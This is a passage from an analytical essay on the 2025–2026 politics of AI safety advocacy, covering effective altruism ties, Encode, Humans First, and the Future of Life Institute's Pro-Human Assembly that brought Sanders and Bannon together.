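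Disowning effective altruism doesn't seem to deflect criticism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and her brother has also denied being a member. The White House memo still named both as builders of the network, and cited her marriage to Holden Karnofsky. Critics on the left care even less about the label, because they object to the money and the ties.

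Disclosure is the remedy most likely to help with both sides. Thibeau wants Congress to make the grantmakers around AI laboratories reveal their networks, which is close to what the former Democratic congressman David Skaggs wanted for the congressional fellows. A donor list that a group publishes itself is less damaging than one a reporter uncovers, though it still gives opponents material, and Wang used Encode's own list of supporters. Thibeau's other demands would be much harder for safety advocates to accept. He wants companies to certify that systems sold to the government will carry out lawful orders without "an engineer's veto", and the government to favor models that anyone can download.

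Chip export controls are another possible point of agreement. National-security conservatives want to keep the chips from China's military, and progressives such as Elizabeth Warren and Sanders also favor some controls. A safety group can support these controls without choosing a party, though Nvidia and other chip sellers will object.

### Trouble from both sides

Anthropic is the clearest example of an organization that has faced hostility from both the left and the right. Its safety commitments brought it into conflict with the Pentagon, and its money hurt Public First's standing with part of the left. But Anthropic is an AI company, so much of this hostility would exist without any critique of longtermism.

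Among advocacy groups, Encode comes closest. Eight House Democrats opposed its bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and two years later an article by Wang in a student newspaper presented Encode as part of an effective altruist plot. The Democrats' opposition was a real loss, but the article is only an annoyance unless it persuades a Republican office to stop taking Encode's calls.

Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in a New York church hall. One organizer came from the climate group Sunrise Movement, and one of the conservatives was an associate of Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the collaboration ended exactly a month later. Humans First became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize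 the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer said, but the left and right worked in completely different ways.

Humans First had lost its left-wing half, a split Kremer blamed on incompatible habits, not longtermism. Some Trump allies then suspected the group was an effective altruist front. Kremer replied that it had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, still signed its May letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. So the suspicion did little to weaken its support on the right.

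### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute had more success at bringing the two sides together. In March 2026 it published 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI, and on September 15 it organized the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to press Congress to act, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked AI "oligarchs" and demanded more human control over the technology.

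The guest list suggests that neither kind of hostility kept many people away. The presidents of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers spoke, as did Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Greg Casar, even though the institute had published the pause letter that Gebru and Bender attacked. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy spoke a day after Trump called the danger a hoax. The institute also launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations at the event.

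The assembly did draw an attack from the far left. In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore of the World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of giving legitimacy to fascists. He also pointed out that the institute had taken $10 million from Elon Musk, and far more from Vitalik Buterin, while its speakers denounced oligarchs. The point about money is fair, but the site is small and treats most of the Democratic Party as an enemy. The unions' presence is better evidence of how the mainstream left views the institute.

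Critics of AI on the left and right share some fears but disagree about policy. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) adds that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred an order from Trump. Other conservatives share the fears but are wary of any new rules. In The Blaze article *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed with Sanders about lost jobs and the power of technology companies but was reluctant to call for more regulation.

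The assembly also required less of its participants than Humans First had. Sanders and Bannon didn't have to run an organization together or agree on a common vocabulary, and each could explain the cause to his own supporters. The coalition's first target, the state legislative sessions that begin in January, suits this arrangement. A state can require companies to test their models or report accidents, but it can't sign a treaty with China or control chip exports. The coalition's members can therefore work on a bill in Texas or New York without first resolving their biggest disagreement.
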